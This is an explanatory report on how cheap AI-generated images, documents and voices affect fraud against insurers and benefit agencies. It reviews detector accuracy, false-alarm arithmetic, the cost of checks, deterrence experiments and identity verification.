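Software that looks for generator traces can be very accurate on the kind of pictures it was trained on. Researchers often report its AUC, the chance that it gives a random fake a higher score than a random real picture. Guessing gives 50 percent. In Gushchin, Abud and colleagues (2026), *REALIS*, a detector that scored 97 percent on an older test set scored 44 percent on realistic pictures from newer generators after the researchers compressed, blurred or otherwise processed them.

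Without retraining, none of the other conventional detectors scored above 55 percent on those pictures. The best retrained one reached 75 percent. Much of the loss came from false alarms on real photographs. Claims photographs have often been through similar processing, because customers send screenshots and apps shrink files before uploading them.

Some detectors may score well partly because of flaws in the test. *Fusion Under Component Failure* found that when the real and synthetic pictures in a collection have been compressed differently, a detector can learn to recognize the compression. *How Fragile Are Training-Free AI-Generated Image Detectors?* (2026) traced a similar flaw to file formats. One method appeared to work better on heavily compressed pictures, but about half of that improvement disappeared once the researchers saved every file in the same way.

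An accurate detector can fail on pictures from a generator it wasn't trained on. In *SciFigDetect* (2026), which covers scientific figures, a detector trained on pictures from one of Google's generators was 97.6 percent accurate on other pictures from that generator but 28.4 percent accurate on pictures from an OpenAI generator. The most encouraging evidence comes from *SSAFE* (2026), whose detector was trained on only 10,000 pictures. It accepted 98.3 percent of real photographs, many of them from recent smartphones, and caught 94 percent of the pictures from OpenAI's GPT-Image-1. With a different training set of 50,000 pictures, the same kind of detector accepted just 30 percent of the real photographs, so insurers would have to test a product on their own claims before trusting it.

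*WildAIGC-Bench* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) is the closest available test to claims work because it uses fakes that people had already circulated as evidence. It tested 24 detectors on 600 AI-made or AI-edited pictures and 638 real ones from news sites, fact-checkers and social media. The ten detectors that examine only visual traces caught 28 percent of the fakes on average and wrongly flagged 12 percent of the real photographs. The best overall was Google's Gemini-3.8-Flash, a general-purpose model, which caught 60 percent and wrongly flagged 1.6 percent.

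Even that result may be too favorable for insurance. General-purpose models can draw on captions and on their knowledge of famous events, though that knowledge wouldn't help with a photograph of a private car. They may also have seen some of the fakes before. On 126 pictures that came with surrounding text or other material, Gemini caught 78 percent with the material in place and 60 percent after the researchers cropped it out.

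Small edits are even harder to detect. Yu and colleagues had the original photographs for 20 of the AI-edited pictures, and in 17 of these pairs most detectors accepted both versions as real. One pair came from a Chinese news report about someone who used AI to remove two parked vehicles from a photograph submitted as proof that a fire hazard had been cleared. None of the 24 detectors accepted the original and rejected the edited version. An insurer that asks for a photograph of completed repairs could face the same problem.

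*AI-Generated Image Detectors Exploit Global Artifacts* (Nebioglu, Bilgiç and Popescu, 2026) explains why a detector can miss an edit. Many editing tools convert the whole picture to another form and back, even when the user changes only one part, and this leaves faint traces everywhere. Detectors react mainly to those traces. When the researchers restored the original pixels outside the edited area and left the false content in place, the detectors largely failed.

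Other methods try to mark the altered area instead of judging the whole picture. They are usually scored by F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when a method marks more of the altered area and less of anything else. In 2025, *Creating Blank Canvas Against AI-enabled Image Forgery* reported scores generally below 0.7 for existing methods on AI edits. *Detecting AI-Generated Forgeries via Iterative Manifold Deviation Amplification* (2026) reported an average of 0.855 for a newer method, but only 0.62 on one of the four test collections. A handler could use the marked area to decide where to look, but these scores don't measure how often the methods mark a real photograph by mistake.

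### Forged documents and cloned voices

People who check documents for a living may not notice a forgery that preserves the original layout. In *Can Loan Processors and Underwriters Spot AI-Edited Statements?*, Ren, Shen and colleagues (2026) had AI agents change the names, addresses and account numbers in 47 genuine bank statements, payslips and tax forms, producing 134 forgeries. They divided the forgeries among three experienced loan reviewers without telling them the files had been altered. The reviewers returned 132 judgments and called 115 files clear. They cited evidence of the forgery in only 14 judgments, or 10.6 percent.

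In all 14 cases, the evidence was a mismatched number. The editing had left some account and taxpayer numbers inconsistent, and the researchers didn't correct them. Reviewers caught 9 of the 23 files where a number conflicted within the same document, 5 of the 78 where it conflicted only with another document in the package, and none of the 31 without a conflict. Some reviewers also complained about odd backgrounds or cropped lines, but the genuine statements had the same features.

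The study had only three reviewers and no genuine files for comparison, so it can't establish a general detection rate. The researchers also work for or with Scam.ai, which has an interest in the subject. But the pattern suggests that handlers should compare numbers across documents, which software can do cheaply, instead of studying fonts. AI models may also be better than people at judging receipts. In the experiment on claims photographs, Gemini 3 Flash judged about 90 percent of the receipts correctly, compared with about 61 percent for people.

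*Eroding Trust in Real Speech* (2026) tested how well listeners tell real voices from fake ones and compared the results with a 2021 study. Accuracy on fake speech barely changed, at 71 percent, but accuracy on genuine speech fell from 73 to 64 percent. Listeners have apparently become more suspicious but no better at telling the difference. An insurer that relied on its call handlers' ears would wrongly suspect about a third of its real customers. Fakes from commercial systems and from systems built like language models were the hardest to recognize, and listeners caught 61 to 66 percent of them.

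Specialists also struggle with the best voice clones. *Same Speaker, Not Human* (2026) tested forensic voice examiners whose casework is in Czech. They usually recognized speech from an older open-source system, but found clones from the commercial service ElevenLabs harder to detect in both languages tested. An examiner may also conclude that a clone and a real recording come from the same speaker, because a good clone preserves the features that examiners compare. A voice match is therefore not enough to confirm that a caller is the customer.

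Reported results for software are much better. In an October 2026 comparison of 28 systems, the two best each made three errors in 4,524 files, according to *Neural Defend Ranks #1 in Global Audio Deepfake Detection Benchmark* (2026), a paper from the company that won. Performance on a fixed set of files may not carry over to phone calls. *SENTRY* (2026) cites research in which detectors tuned on a standard test did up to ten times worse on real-world audio. It also warns that phone fraud can be over before anyone analyzes the recording. But insurers usually pay days after a call, so they have time to check the recording first.

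### Why half of the flags can be wrong

A detector with good error rates can still produce mostly false alarms if fakes are rare. Suppose an insurer receives 100,000 claims, of which 2 percent contain fakes. Its detector catches 90 percent of the fakes and wrongly flags 2 percent of the honest claims. It flags 1,800 of the 2,000 fakes and 1,960 of the 98,000 honest claims, so only 48 percent of the flagged claims contain fakes.

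If 0.5 percent of claims contain fakes, the detector flags 450 of them along with 1,990 honest claims, so 18 percent of the flags are right. If 10 percent contain fakes, the same detector flags 9,000 of them along with 1,800 honest claims, and 83 percent of the flags are right. An insurer therefore can't interpret a flag without some idea of how common fakes are, which the published fraud figures don't provide.

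The table repeats the calculation with error rates from the experiments above.

| Who or what screens | Fakes caught | Honest claims flagged | Flags that are right if 0.5% of claims contain fakes | If 2% do | If 10% do |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example detector | 90% | 2% | 18% | 48% | 83% |
| Gemini-3.8-Flash (Yu and colleagues) | 60% | 1.6% | 16% | 44% | 81% |
| Average of ten visual detectors (Yu and colleagues) | 28% | 12% | 1% | 5% | 21% |
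| Untrained people (Tan and colleagues) | 65% | 36% | 1% | 4% | 17% |

A flag from Gemini is nearly as likely to be right as one from the example detector, although Gemini misses 800 of the 2,000 fakes and the example detector misses only 200. Flags are reliable mainly when a detector rarely flags honest claims. If the example detector caught every fake, 51 percent of its flags would be right. If it still missed 200 fakes but wrongly flagged only 1 percent of honest claims, 65 percent would be right. The detection rate still matters for deterrence. The average visual detector catches 28 percent of fakes, barely more than the 25 percent needed to make cheating unprofitable in the earlier example.

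A correct flag shows that someone used AI on a picture, not that the claim is false. Yu and colleagues asked the general-purpose models to count AI enhancement as AI use, so some correct flags will fall on honest claims. Such flags could be common if AI editing tools are as widespread as Verisk's survey suggests. An insurer therefore has to follow up a flag by checking whether the loss happened.

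### What checks cost and save

The best evidence on whether such follow-up checks pay for themselves comes from injury claims. *The Economics of Insurance Fraud Investigation* (D'Arcy, Derrig and Weisberg, 2010) studies independent medical examinations, in which a doctor chosen by the insurer examines the claimant. In its worked example, an examination costs $300, and the patient has run up $2,000 in physical therapy bills and will probably add another $200. The examination would show that the extra treatment is unnecessary, which would save the patient's own insurer $200 and save the other driver's insurer $360 on the pain-and-suffering award.

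The examination saves $560 in total, but the insurer that orders it may lose $100. In a market with many insurers, each has too little reason to investigate because competitors receive much of the benefit.

The Massachusetts data fit this account. In three samples of claims from 1993 and 1996, examinations roughly broke even for the insurer that paid the first medical bills, with results from a net saving of 0.2 percent to a net loss of 0.8 percent. When D'Arcy and colleagues included payments by the other driver's insurer, the net saving was 3.8 to 8.7 percent. These are comparisons of average payments, and adjusters chose whom to examine, so part of the saving may reflect differences between the examined claims and the others.

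In the sample with the largest saving, nearly half of the gross saving came from claimants who never turned up for the examination. The insurer pays a reduced fee when that happens, so requesting an examination can save more than carrying it out. Asking to inspect damaged cars might similarly deter claims for cars that don't exist, although some honest claimants would also give up.

Medical examinations saved 14.4 percent on moderately suspicious claims and broke even on slightly suspicious ones. They lost money on claims with no suspicion and on highly suspicious ones. D'Arcy and colleagues explain that a doctor can show that treatment is excessive, but showing that an accident never happened takes a special investigation.

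A fixed fee for reading documents can be much lower. Ren and colleagues paid each loan reviewer $25 or $30 for a package of more than 40 files, or about 60 to 70 cents a file. The reviewers found evidence of forgery in one file in ten, so reading at that price does not replace calling the bank that issued a statement.

Some checks cost almost nothing extra. A representative of the Dutch Association of Insurers hoped that AI fraud was still limited in car insurance because insurers often send customers to a particular garage, where staff see the car anyway. Travel and home insurers sometimes accept a single photograph or receipt, so any further check adds to their costs.

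### Claims too small to repay checking

To work out which claims are worth checking, suppose an insurer uses the example detector and all claims are for the same amount. For illustration, assume the software costs €0.50 per claim, an hour of a handler's time costs €40, and a visit to inspect the damage costs €150. A full audit costs €280, which is the European insurer's actual average. Assume too that the follow-up check always shows whether a claim is false, and that the insurer then pays nothing on a false one.

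If 2 percent of claims contain fakes, screening 100,000 claims with detection software costs €50,000, and auditing the 3,760 flagged ones costs about €1.05 million. The insurer stops 1,800 false claims, so it breaks even when each is worth about €610. Without the software, it would have to audit claims at random and would break even only if each false claim were worth €14,000.

| Follow-up check on every flagged claim | Smallest claim worth checking if 0.5% contain fakes | If 2% do | If 10% do |
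|---|---|---|---|
| One hour of a handler's time (€40) | €330 | €110 | €50 |
| Visit (€150) | €920 | €340 | €190 |
| Full audit (€280) | €1,630 | €610 | €340 |

At the European insurer's average payment of €1,284, a full audit of flagged claims therefore saves money if 2 percent contain fakes but loses money if 0.5 percent do. For claims below about €100, even an hour of checking loses money unless fakes are very common. The South Korean woman's 39 claims averaged roughly $435. For claims of that size, fully auditing each flagged claim would lose money if 2 percent contained fakes, but calling the hospital would save money.

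The smallest claim worth a full audit rises quickly as the detector gets worse. If 2 percent of claims contain fakes, it is about €680 with Gemini's error rates. With the average error rates of the ten visual detectors, it is more than €6,000, because the insurer audits about 22 claims for every fake it finds.

Padding is also harder to police than these figures suggest, because an insurer that still pays for the real damage saves only the padded amount. On a €1,400 claim padded by €300, a full audit costs nearly as much as it could save, even if the insurer already knows the claim is false. Under the English rule, the insurer would refuse the whole €1,400, so a suspected exaggeration is much more worth investigating.

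The limits omit the delay and offense to honest customers, which would raise them, and the deterrent effect of checks, which would lower them. For small claims, the cheapest useful check is often a call to someone other than the claimant, but for a stained sofa or a lost ring there may be nobody to call.

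## What deters false claims

When an insurer has nobody to call to verify a claim for a stained sofa or a lost ring, its best hope is to deter false claims. Deterrence depends on the chance of detection (*q* in the earlier formula), the severity of the penalty (*k*) and the person's own reluctance to commit fraud, which the audit models treat as a moral cost.

Many people are reluctant to make a false claim even when they can't be punished for it. In an online experiment with 956 people, Feess, Nguyen and Noy (2025, *Is Investment in Prevention Correlated with Insurance Fraud?*) told participants who had suffered a loss that they could report a larger one without any risk of punishment. Another participant had to cover most of the loss. About 47 percent inflated it, and roughly half told the truth. Real claimants may feel less sympathy for a company than for another participant. The paper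 also cites an experiment in which people's survey answers about insurance fraud had no significant correlation with their behavior, so the 36 percent who told Verisk they might edit evidence may not predict how many people would.

For people who are willing to cheat, the chance of detection matters more than the size of the penalty. A detected cheat loses the payment *t* as well as the penalty *k*, so the expected loss is *q*(*t* + *k*), where *q* is the chance of detection. For the European insurer's average claim of €1,284, with a penalty of three times the claim and a 10 percent chance of detection, raising that chance by a tenth, to 11 percent, adds €51 to the expected loss, while raising the penalty by a tenth adds €39. *L'introduction d'un stimulus dissuasif pour contrer la majoration excessive des réclamations* (Bacher and Blais, 2005) reports that criminologists have observed the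 same ranking, but that few studies have examined severity closely and that measured deterrent effects are usually weak and inconsistent.

### What fraud totals leave out

Insurers and benefits agencies publish how much fraud they catch. These totals, such as the £638,000 a day that Aviva reported for 2025, can't include false claims that people considered but never filed.

Successful deterrence can make an insurer's fraud detection figures look worse. An insurer that receives 1,000 false claims and catches 30 percent of them reports 300. If a warning deters 200 of those claims and the detection rate stays the same, the insurer reports only 240, although it pays 560 false claims instead of 700.

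American public bodies measure results in much the same way. Shi (2023) notes in *Monitoring for Waste* that federal inspectors general report to Congress only the waste they uncover directly, and that policymakers judged Medicare's largest audit program by the money it recovered. In that program, private firms reviewed hospital stays that Medicare had already paid for and earned a share of the money they recovered for unnecessary ones. At the program's peak, they audited 4 percent of admissions.

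Shi compared neighboring hospitals audited by different firms, some more aggressive than others, before and after Medicare's audit program expanded in 2011. When the share of admissions audited rose by one percentage point, admissions fell by 2 percent, and they stayed lower after auditing eased. Each dollar spent on monitoring saved Medicare $24 to $29, and 89 percent of the saving came from deterred admissions. Recovered money alone came to about $3 per dollar spent.

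An insurer can't estimate the fraud it deters by multiplying the fraud it detects by a similar factor. Estimates that Shi cites range from 42 cents deterred per dollar of adjustment in tax audits to $7 per dollar of settlement in whistleblower lawsuits. Many of the unnecessary hospital stays were errors of judgment, and hospitals responded partly by buying software to check whether patients needed admission. A household that files a claim every few years has much less opportunity than a hospital to learn how often anyone checks.

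### A letter about the penalties

Blais and Bacher (2007), in *Situational Deterrence and Claim Padding*, tested a warning letter on claimants at four Canadian insurers. They randomly chose which customers claiming for a theft at home would get the letter, which reminded them of the punishment for insurance fraud. The insurers handled the other claims as usual. The letter arrived when customers could exaggerate their losses, and those who received it were less likely to pad their claims, however it was delivered.

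Two earlier trials in Quebec had less consistent results. In the first, from 2000, insurers paid less to customers who had received a warning letter, but the payments also reflected the adjusters' decisions. In the second, Bacher and Blais therefore looked at the amounts customers claimed, using 80 theft claims at one insurer. They sent 43 claimants a letter signed by a company executive and the director of the Insurance Bureau of Canada. It described the consequences of padding and said that most Quebec policyholders consider padding dishonest. The claim form also listed the criminal penalties for fraud below the space for the signature.

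Customers who received the letter claimed C$3,443 on average, 19 percent less than the C$4,229 claimed by the others. But theft claims vary so much that a gap of this size could easily arise by chance (p = 0.30). A trial would need about 550 claims to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference that large. The result is compatible with the later finding at four insurers but adds little evidence for it.

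The letter may also have affected the adjusters. Their doubts about a claim seemed to reduce the payment less when the customer had received the letter. Bacher and Blais suggest that adjusters trusted warned customers more, but they could not test this. If they are right, an insurer that sends warnings should make sure its staff check those claims as carefully as any others.

These letters combined a threat with an appeal to shared standards, so the trials don't show which part worked. Bacher and Blais describe an older experiment with a much more specific threat. In 1985, a cable television company wrote to customers with illegal connections, listed the penalties, announced home inspections within two weeks and offered a pardon to anyone who came forward. Sixty-five percent of them came forward. An insurer could similarly tell claimants that it will call the shop that issued a receipt, and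 let them correct their claim first. None of the insurance trials tested that combination.

### Appeals to honesty

Insurers can appeal to customers' honesty instead of threatening them. The most encouraging results come from *Using behavioural science to reduce opportunistic insurance fraud* (Mitchell and Cheung, 2020). Mitchell and Cheung, of the consultancy Decision Technology (Dectech), ran the trials for Britain's Insurance Fraud Bureau. In the main trial, 12,216 motor insurance customers filled in a mock application or claim form that asked, among other things, whether they had ever been caught speeding. Some first saw one of 18 pop-up messages.

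The researchers couldn't tell which individuals lied, so they estimated how many people in the whole sample had really been caught speeding. They gave two groups the same list of statements, except that one group's list also included a statement about being caught speeding, and asked only how many were true of them. The difference between the two groups' average counts gave the estimated share of people who had been caught.

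The average message reduced estimated lying by 36 percent on applications and 37 percent on claims. The most effective message told people that most customers fill in the form honestly, and it reduced lying by an estimated 65 percent across both. Messages about how insurers investigate fraud reduced it by 44 percent on applications and 50 percent on claims. But participants had no money at stake, and hiding a speeding offense is different from inflating a loss.

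Martuza, Skard and colleagues (2022) tested honesty prompts on 5,704 customers filing real claims online with a large Nordic insurer in *Do honesty‐nudges really work?*. Some customers signed at the beginning of the form, some read a message about how other people behave, some read a message about solidarity, and some saw a combination. None of the prompts significantly reduced any indicator of fraud. The only clear change was that customers who saw a prompt wrote longer descriptions of their losses.

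That finding seriously challenges the Dectech results, because two of the prompts closely resembled messages that had worked on the mock forms. But it doesn't prove that prompts are useless. As Feess and colleagues explain, the researchers couldn't observe which claims were false, so they relied on substitutes such as the amount claimed and how often claims were rejected. If 8 percent of claims were false, as at the European insurer, a prompt that stopped a third of them would change fewer than three claims in 100, and ordinary variation between claims could easily hide so small an effect.

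An effect too small for such a trial to detect could still be worthwhile. A prompt that dissuaded 1 percent of the European insurer's 40,000 cheats would save it about €240,000, and adding a sentence to an online form costs almost nothing.

The evidence from life insurance falls between the two. In *Counteracting dishonesty strategies*, Christodoulou, Samuell and colleagues worked with an insurer in Oceania whose applicants told an adviser whether they smoked, then answered the same question by phone. All of the roughly 4,100 applicants first heard a recorded reminder of their duty to answer accurately, and the researchers added a message to the recording for some of them.

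With the standard recording, a net 2.97 percent of applicants changed their answer to admit smoking. The figure was about 3.7 percent when the recording added that false answers could raise other customers' prices, a difference that could be due to chance. It was 4.35 percent when the recording described the insurer's charitable work. Christodoulou and colleagues report this last increase over the standard recording as significant, but a two-sided comparison of the two groups gives a p-value of about 0.06, just above the usual 0.05 threshold. They calculated that they would have needed about 5,800 applications to detect an effect of that size reliably. Even in the most honest group, fewer than 10 percent of applicants admitted smoking, while 15 to 16 percent of the population smokes.

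The same researchers cite an experiment at newspaper stands where people could take a paper without paying. An appeal to honesty raised payments from 10 to 25 percent of the price, and a reminder that stealing is illegal had no effect. The results of the theft letters seem to show the opposite, perhaps because a claimant is dealing with a company that can investigate, whereas nobody was watching the newspapers. No trial has compared threats with moral appeals on real insurance claims, so an insurer has little basis for preferring one to the other.

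### Checks before payment and prosecution afterwards

Much stronger evidence comes from American ambulance companies. Medicare pays for ambulance rides to dialysis only when a patient can't travel safely any other way. Between 2003 and 2017 it spent $7.7 billion on 37.5 million non-emergency rides, many for patients who didn't qualify. *Ambulance Taxis* (Eliason, League and colleagues, 2025) compared the government's two responses, prosecuting or suing companies after paying them and requiring approval before paying.

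The approval rule, known as prior authorization, required companies to submit evidence of medical need before Medicare would pay for a patient's regular rides. The rule began in three states in December 2014 and spread to five more and Washington, DC, in January 2016, so the researchers could compare districts with and without it. They also compared districts where prosecutors or whistleblowers had brought cases with districts where they had not.

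Prior authorization cut payments by 68 percent almost immediately, and the reduction lasted. The first criminal case in a district cut payments by about 19 percent over the next two years, though this estimate was only marginally statistically significant. Civil lawsuits had no measurable effect, even though the law allows triple damages. The researchers found no evidence that prior authorization harmed patients' health.

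Eliason and colleagues say the lawsuits achieved so little because the companies were unlikely to be caught and many couldn't have paid the penalties anyway. A court can order triple damages, but a small firm with few assets loses only what it has. Refusing payment works even when the cheat has no money.

The comparison has limits. Fraud was a crime throughout, so the 19 percent measures the effect of one more local prosecution, and there might have been far more fraud without any criminal law. The 68 percent includes both rides that Medicare refused to pay for and rides that companies never tried to bill. Lawsuits can deter defendants with more to lose, since the $7 estimate for whistleblower cases comes from a study of large institutions. The hospital audits worked even though they came after payment, because they covered many admissions and a hospital can't close and reopen under another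 name.

Nobody can seek approval for a car accident in advance, so the closest an insurer can come is verifying the claim before paying it. Prosecutors had already accused some ambulance operators of manipulating their documentation, and chatbots now make that easier. The approval rule would probably keep much of its effect if Medicare confirmed directly with the patient's doctor that an ambulance was needed, but the study didn't test that.

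### What cheap fakes change

None of these experiments involved synthetic media, so what follows is inference. A visible warning should still deter opportunists, because it acts on their reluctance to cheat and their beliefs about detection and penalties, which cheap fakes don't directly change. But cheap fakes do make cheating more profitable. If faking the evidence once cost €200 and is now free, a warning would have to raise the perceived chance of detection by about four percentage points to offset the saving on the European insurer's average claim. It is unknown whether a sentence on a claim form can do that.

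Opportunists can also be penalized, because they claim in their own names and need insurance again next year. Bacher and Blais cite research on domestic violence in which people with a job and a spouse were less likely to reoffend after an arrest, apparently because they had more to lose. Their sample of 80 claims was too small to show whether the letter worked better on people who had jobs or owned homes.

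Penalties have much less effect on a ring that uses stolen identities or operates from abroad. If the insurer refuses a claim, the ring loses only what it spent on the claim, including the identity. Suppose an identity costs €100 and the false evidence is free. A claim for €1,284 then remains profitable on average unless the insurer refuses at least 92 percent of such claims, however severe the legal penalty. If a usable identity cost €400, for example because the insurer only accepted claims from established customers, the figure would fall to 69 percent. The ambulance study partly supports this reasoning, since penalties did little against firms that couldn't pay them, but nobody has measured how penalties affect rings that make insurance claims.

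Prison stops the people who are caught, but a ring that understood the odds would have little to fear from sentencing alone. Aviva secured 37 years of custodial and suspended sentences in 2025 for the most serious offenses, which averages less than a day for each of the 18,400 suspect claims it uncovered that year.

Deterrence depends on the risk people perceive, which may differ from the real one. In Verisk's survey, slightly more consumers expected legal action for altering evidence (60 percent) than expected the insurer to refuse the claim (57 percent). Since few suspicious claims lead to prosecution, consumers seem to overestimate how severe the penalty is.

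Only 22 percent of consumers thought insurers "very likely" to detect a deepfake, about the same as for an edited photograph. Claims professionals were more optimistic, with 58 percent "very confident" of detecting edits to real pictures or videos and 32 percent of detecting deepfakes. The detection experiments support the consumers' view more than the professionals'. A single survey can't show whether news about AI has changed these opinions.

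Rumors that fakes succeed could increase fraud even if insurers caught them as often as before. Suppose fake evidence is free to make and the penalty is three times the claim. Someone who believes the insurer catches 30 percent of invented claims would expect to lose €257 on average by filing one for €1,284. If a friend's story lowers that belief to 20 percent, they would expect to gain €257. Insurers may add to such rumors. Insurance Business' *AI is making fake claims easy. Australia's insurers are fighting back together* (2026) describes doctored photographs as "a few taps away" and reports that insurers say their defenses haven't kept pace.

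No study has tested whether coverage of this kind encourages false claims, and research on other offenses gives no clear prediction. Bacher and Blais review a theory that people who get away with an offense, or hear of others who do, become more willing to commit it. When researchers tested the theory on drunk driving, people who saw a higher risk of arrest were less likely to plan to drive drunk, but hearing that others had escaped punishment didn't reliably make people think the risk was lower.

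## Benefit programs: false claims on the state

Benefit agencies face the same cheaply generated fakes as insurers but have fewer ways to respond. An insurer can turn away a risky customer, raise premiums to cover its losses or decline to renew a policy. An agency has to pay everyone who meets the legal conditions, and taxpayers cover what it loses.

An agency also has less time than an insurer to check a claim. A late insurance payment for a dented door is annoying, but a late benefit payment can leave a household unable to buy food. In *Combating Fraud*, Bagdoyan (2026), a director at the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending, told Congress that state managers of unemployment insurance have to meet federal requirements for prompt payment while they verify claimants' identities. During the COVID-19 pandemic, some relief programs let applicants vouch for their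 own identity or eligibility to get money to people quickly.

Agencies also owe recipients due process. The US Supreme Court held in *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970) that a state must offer welfare recipients a hearing before it ends their benefits. An agency that suspects fraud may therefore have to keep paying until it has made its case, whereas an insurer can withhold payment while it investigates.

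### How much is fraud and how much is error

Insurers could measure the fraud they miss by auditing a random sample of paid claims. Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) similarly has a specialist team check a sample of benefit claims every year. According to DWP's *Fraud and error in the benefit system* (2026), the department overpaid £9.9 billion in the year to March 2026, or 3.2 percent of the £308.6 billion it spent. Fraud accounted for 2.2 percent of spending, or about £6.8 billion. Claimants' mistakes accounted for 0.6 percent and officials' mistakes for 0.4 percent.

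DWP counts an overpayment as fraud if the claimant should have understood the effect of a false or missing statement and reviewers find evidence of intent to deceive, or merely suspect it. Because suspicion is enough, DWP's fraud figure probably includes some honest mistakes. An insurer would need more than suspicion to defend refusing a claim before the Financial Ombudsman Service.

| Benefit | Spending | Lost to fraud | Lost to claimant error | Lost to official error | Main causes |
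|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Universal Credit (low income) | £79.2 billion | 6.8% | 0.9% | 0.8% | Undeclared earnings, partners and savings |
| Personal Independence Payment (disability) | £28.5 billion | 1.4% | 0.7% | 0.2% | Unreported improvement in the person's condition |
| Housing Benefit (rent) | £12.9 billion | 3.6% | 2.1% | 0.5% | Undeclared savings |
| Pension Credit (low-income pensioners) | £6.1 billion | 3.5% | 4.6% | 2.0% | Undeclared savings, long stays abroad |

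Universal Credit accounts for about four-fifths of the money lost to fraud. More than 60 percent of that benefit's fraud comes from undeclared earnings, partners and savings, which claimants mostly hide by omission. A claimant who doesn't mention that a partner has moved in needs no photograph or invoice. Generative tools can hardly reduce the fabrication cost *f* for this kind of fraud, because it was already close to zero.

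Fraud in Personal Independence Payment rose from 0.4 to 1.4 percent of spending in a year. The main cause was claimants failing to report that their condition had improved, rather than AI. DWP also excludes from the headline rate £1.03 billion in overpayments to disabled people who, in its view, could not reasonably have known to report a change. That is more than the £660 million of overpayments it does count for this benefit, so the published rate depends heavily on what reviewers think a claimant should have known.

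The overall overpayment rate hardly moved, from 3.3 to 3.2 percent, so the survey shows no sign of a surge caused by AI, though it could miss one. A reviewer who accepts a forged tenancy agreement will record the payment as correct. The survey also excludes Universal Credit advances, the loans that new claimants can get before their first regular payment, so it would not count an impostor who took an advance and disappeared. The National Audit Office's *Department for Work and Pensions accounts 2025-26* still reports a qualified opinion on the accounts because of the amount of fraud and error in benefits other than the State Pension.

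American figures mix fraud and error. GAO's *Improper Payments* puts the total of federal agencies' own estimates at $186 billion for fiscal year 2025, of which $153 billion was overpayments. Unemployment insurance accounted for $5.6 billion, or 14.9 percent of what the program paid out. The total rose by $24 billion in a year, largely because some programs had reported no estimate the year before. Temporary Assistance for Needy Families, a large welfare program, still reports no estimate.

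The total also includes $14.3 billion of "unknown" payments, which agencies cannot classify because the paperwork is missing or inadequate. A clinic that uses a chatbot to fake the missing notes may make an unknown payment look proper, which would lower the reported rate of improper payments.

Bagdoyan gives a separate GAO estimate for fraud alone of $233 billion to $521 billion a year across the federal government. It uses data from 2018 to 2022, which include pandemic spending. Agencies reported an average of about $212 billion a year in improper payments over that period, and fraud should be only part of that total. Either the agencies' figures leave out a great deal of fraud or GAO's estimate is too high.

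The largest fraud estimate for one type of program is for pandemic unemployment benefits. GAO's *Unemployment Insurance* extrapolates from a sample of payments and puts fraud between April 2020 and May 2023 at $100 billion to $135 billion, or 11 to 15 percent of the benefits paid. The Labor Department accepted that fraud had been rampant early on but said GAO's model "likely overestimates the level of fraud", according to Government Executive's *Pandemic unemployment fraud as high as $135B, watchdog says* (2023). By May 2023, states had recovered $1.2 billion in fraudulent payments, about 1 percent of the estimate, which suggests that an agency that pays before checking claims is unlikely to get much of the money back.

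### Proving who is claiming

Criminals who took pandemic benefits relied heavily on stolen identities. Bagdoyan cites a federal oversight committee's estimate that three relief programs paid about $79 billion to applicants using more than 1.4 million potentially stolen or invalid Social Security numbers. Most states now check identity before they pay. The American Bazaar reports that the Labor Department has told governors to require these checks and has threatened to cut funding to states that fail to curb fraud.

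In the online check that Cruz Cain (2026) describes in *Identity Verification*, the applicant enters details such as a name, date of birth and Social Security number, and the verification service uses official records to work out which person they belong to. It then checks that a photographed passport or driver's license is unaltered and that its numbers are valid. Finally, it compares the picture on the document with a selfie and sends a code to a phone number it has validated for the applicant.

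Synthetic media threaten the two steps that rely on pictures. A generated image of a license might pass for a photograph of a real one, and a generated face might match the face on it. But a fake image does not create a record in the state's license database, and an impostor still needs control of a phone number that the service accepts.

In May 2025 the agency that runs Login.gov, the US government's sign-in service, disclosed that suspect accounts had passed its checks at the second of three federal identity assurance levels, where the evidence can include a selfie. Its fraud team investigated all of them, found signs of fraud and predicted that attempts would become exponentially more sophisticated. Cruz Cain does not say how the accounts got through, so the episode does not prove that deepfakes defeated the check.

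A face-to-face check avoids the problem of false selfies because an employee compares the applicant with the license. Arkansas and Hawaii use the Postal Service as well as Login.gov to verify unemployment claimants, according to *ID Verification*, a guide from the National Employment Law Project, a workers' rights advocacy group. Applicants who use the Postal Service have to get to a post office, which is harder for people who are ill or live far away.

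Strict identity checks at the start of a claim don't stop someone from taking it over later. The UI Integrity Center's *Fraud Advisory* (2026), written for state unemployment agencies, describes attempts in North Dakota to hijack accounts that had already passed an identity check. An AI phone system calls North Dakota residents, tells them they have $4,000 in unclaimed benefits and asks for personal details. It can hold a conversation and answer simple questions. Its script recently changed from unemployment to disability benefits.

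The fraudsters in that scheme use synthetic speech to get information from residents, without needing to imitate a particular person. An impostor can then use the information to log in and change the bank account that receives the benefit. A voice clone could also help an impostor pass the check at an agency that identifies callers by voice. North Dakota responds by auditing bank account changes, daily when the risk is high. The audits work whether the impostor used a voice clone, a stolen password or a persuasive lie.

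Evermore and Parker's *State Approaches to Unemployment Insurance Program Integrity* (2026) reports survey responses from 34 of the 53 state and territorial agencies. The two most common types of fraud were false claimant identities and fictitious employers. Many agencies said that they flag most suspected fraud before paying and that only a small part of their overpayments went to criminals. Most of the money lost therefore seems to go to real claimants who should have received less or nothing, much as in Britain. But the agencies were assessing their own performance, and they cannot count fraud they never suspected.

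Automation favors the impostor because software can use the same identity many times. Suppose a stolen identity costs $100, the rest of the evidence is free and a successful claim brings $4,000. If the impostor files in one state, the scheme is profitable on average unless that state stops at least 97.5 percent of such claims. If software files the same claim in ten states, they must stop at least 99.75 percent. States can reduce this advantage by sharing data, and the UI Integrity Center urges them to look for Social Security numbers that have appeared in several states within a year.

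Staff have to review flagged claims by hand, and Evermore and Parker found that this review was the bottleneck. If bots send thousands of applications, as officials told GAO they can, genuine applicants wait longer for their money even if the agency rejects every false application.

### Medical letters, leases and case notes

Claimants also submit documents about their circumstances. Disability claims draw on medical evidence, and Universal Credit can include money for rent and childcare. A claimant might use AI to forge a doctor's letter, raise the rent on a tenancy agreement or add hours to a nursery invoice. The South Korean insurance cases show that forged medical documents can bring in money for months or years. The British and American fraud totals do not separate forged documents from other false statements.

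A call to the hospital, landlord or nursery would expose most of these forgeries, unless the landlord or nursery is part of the scheme. A call also does little to verify symptoms like the sore necks in the insurance models.

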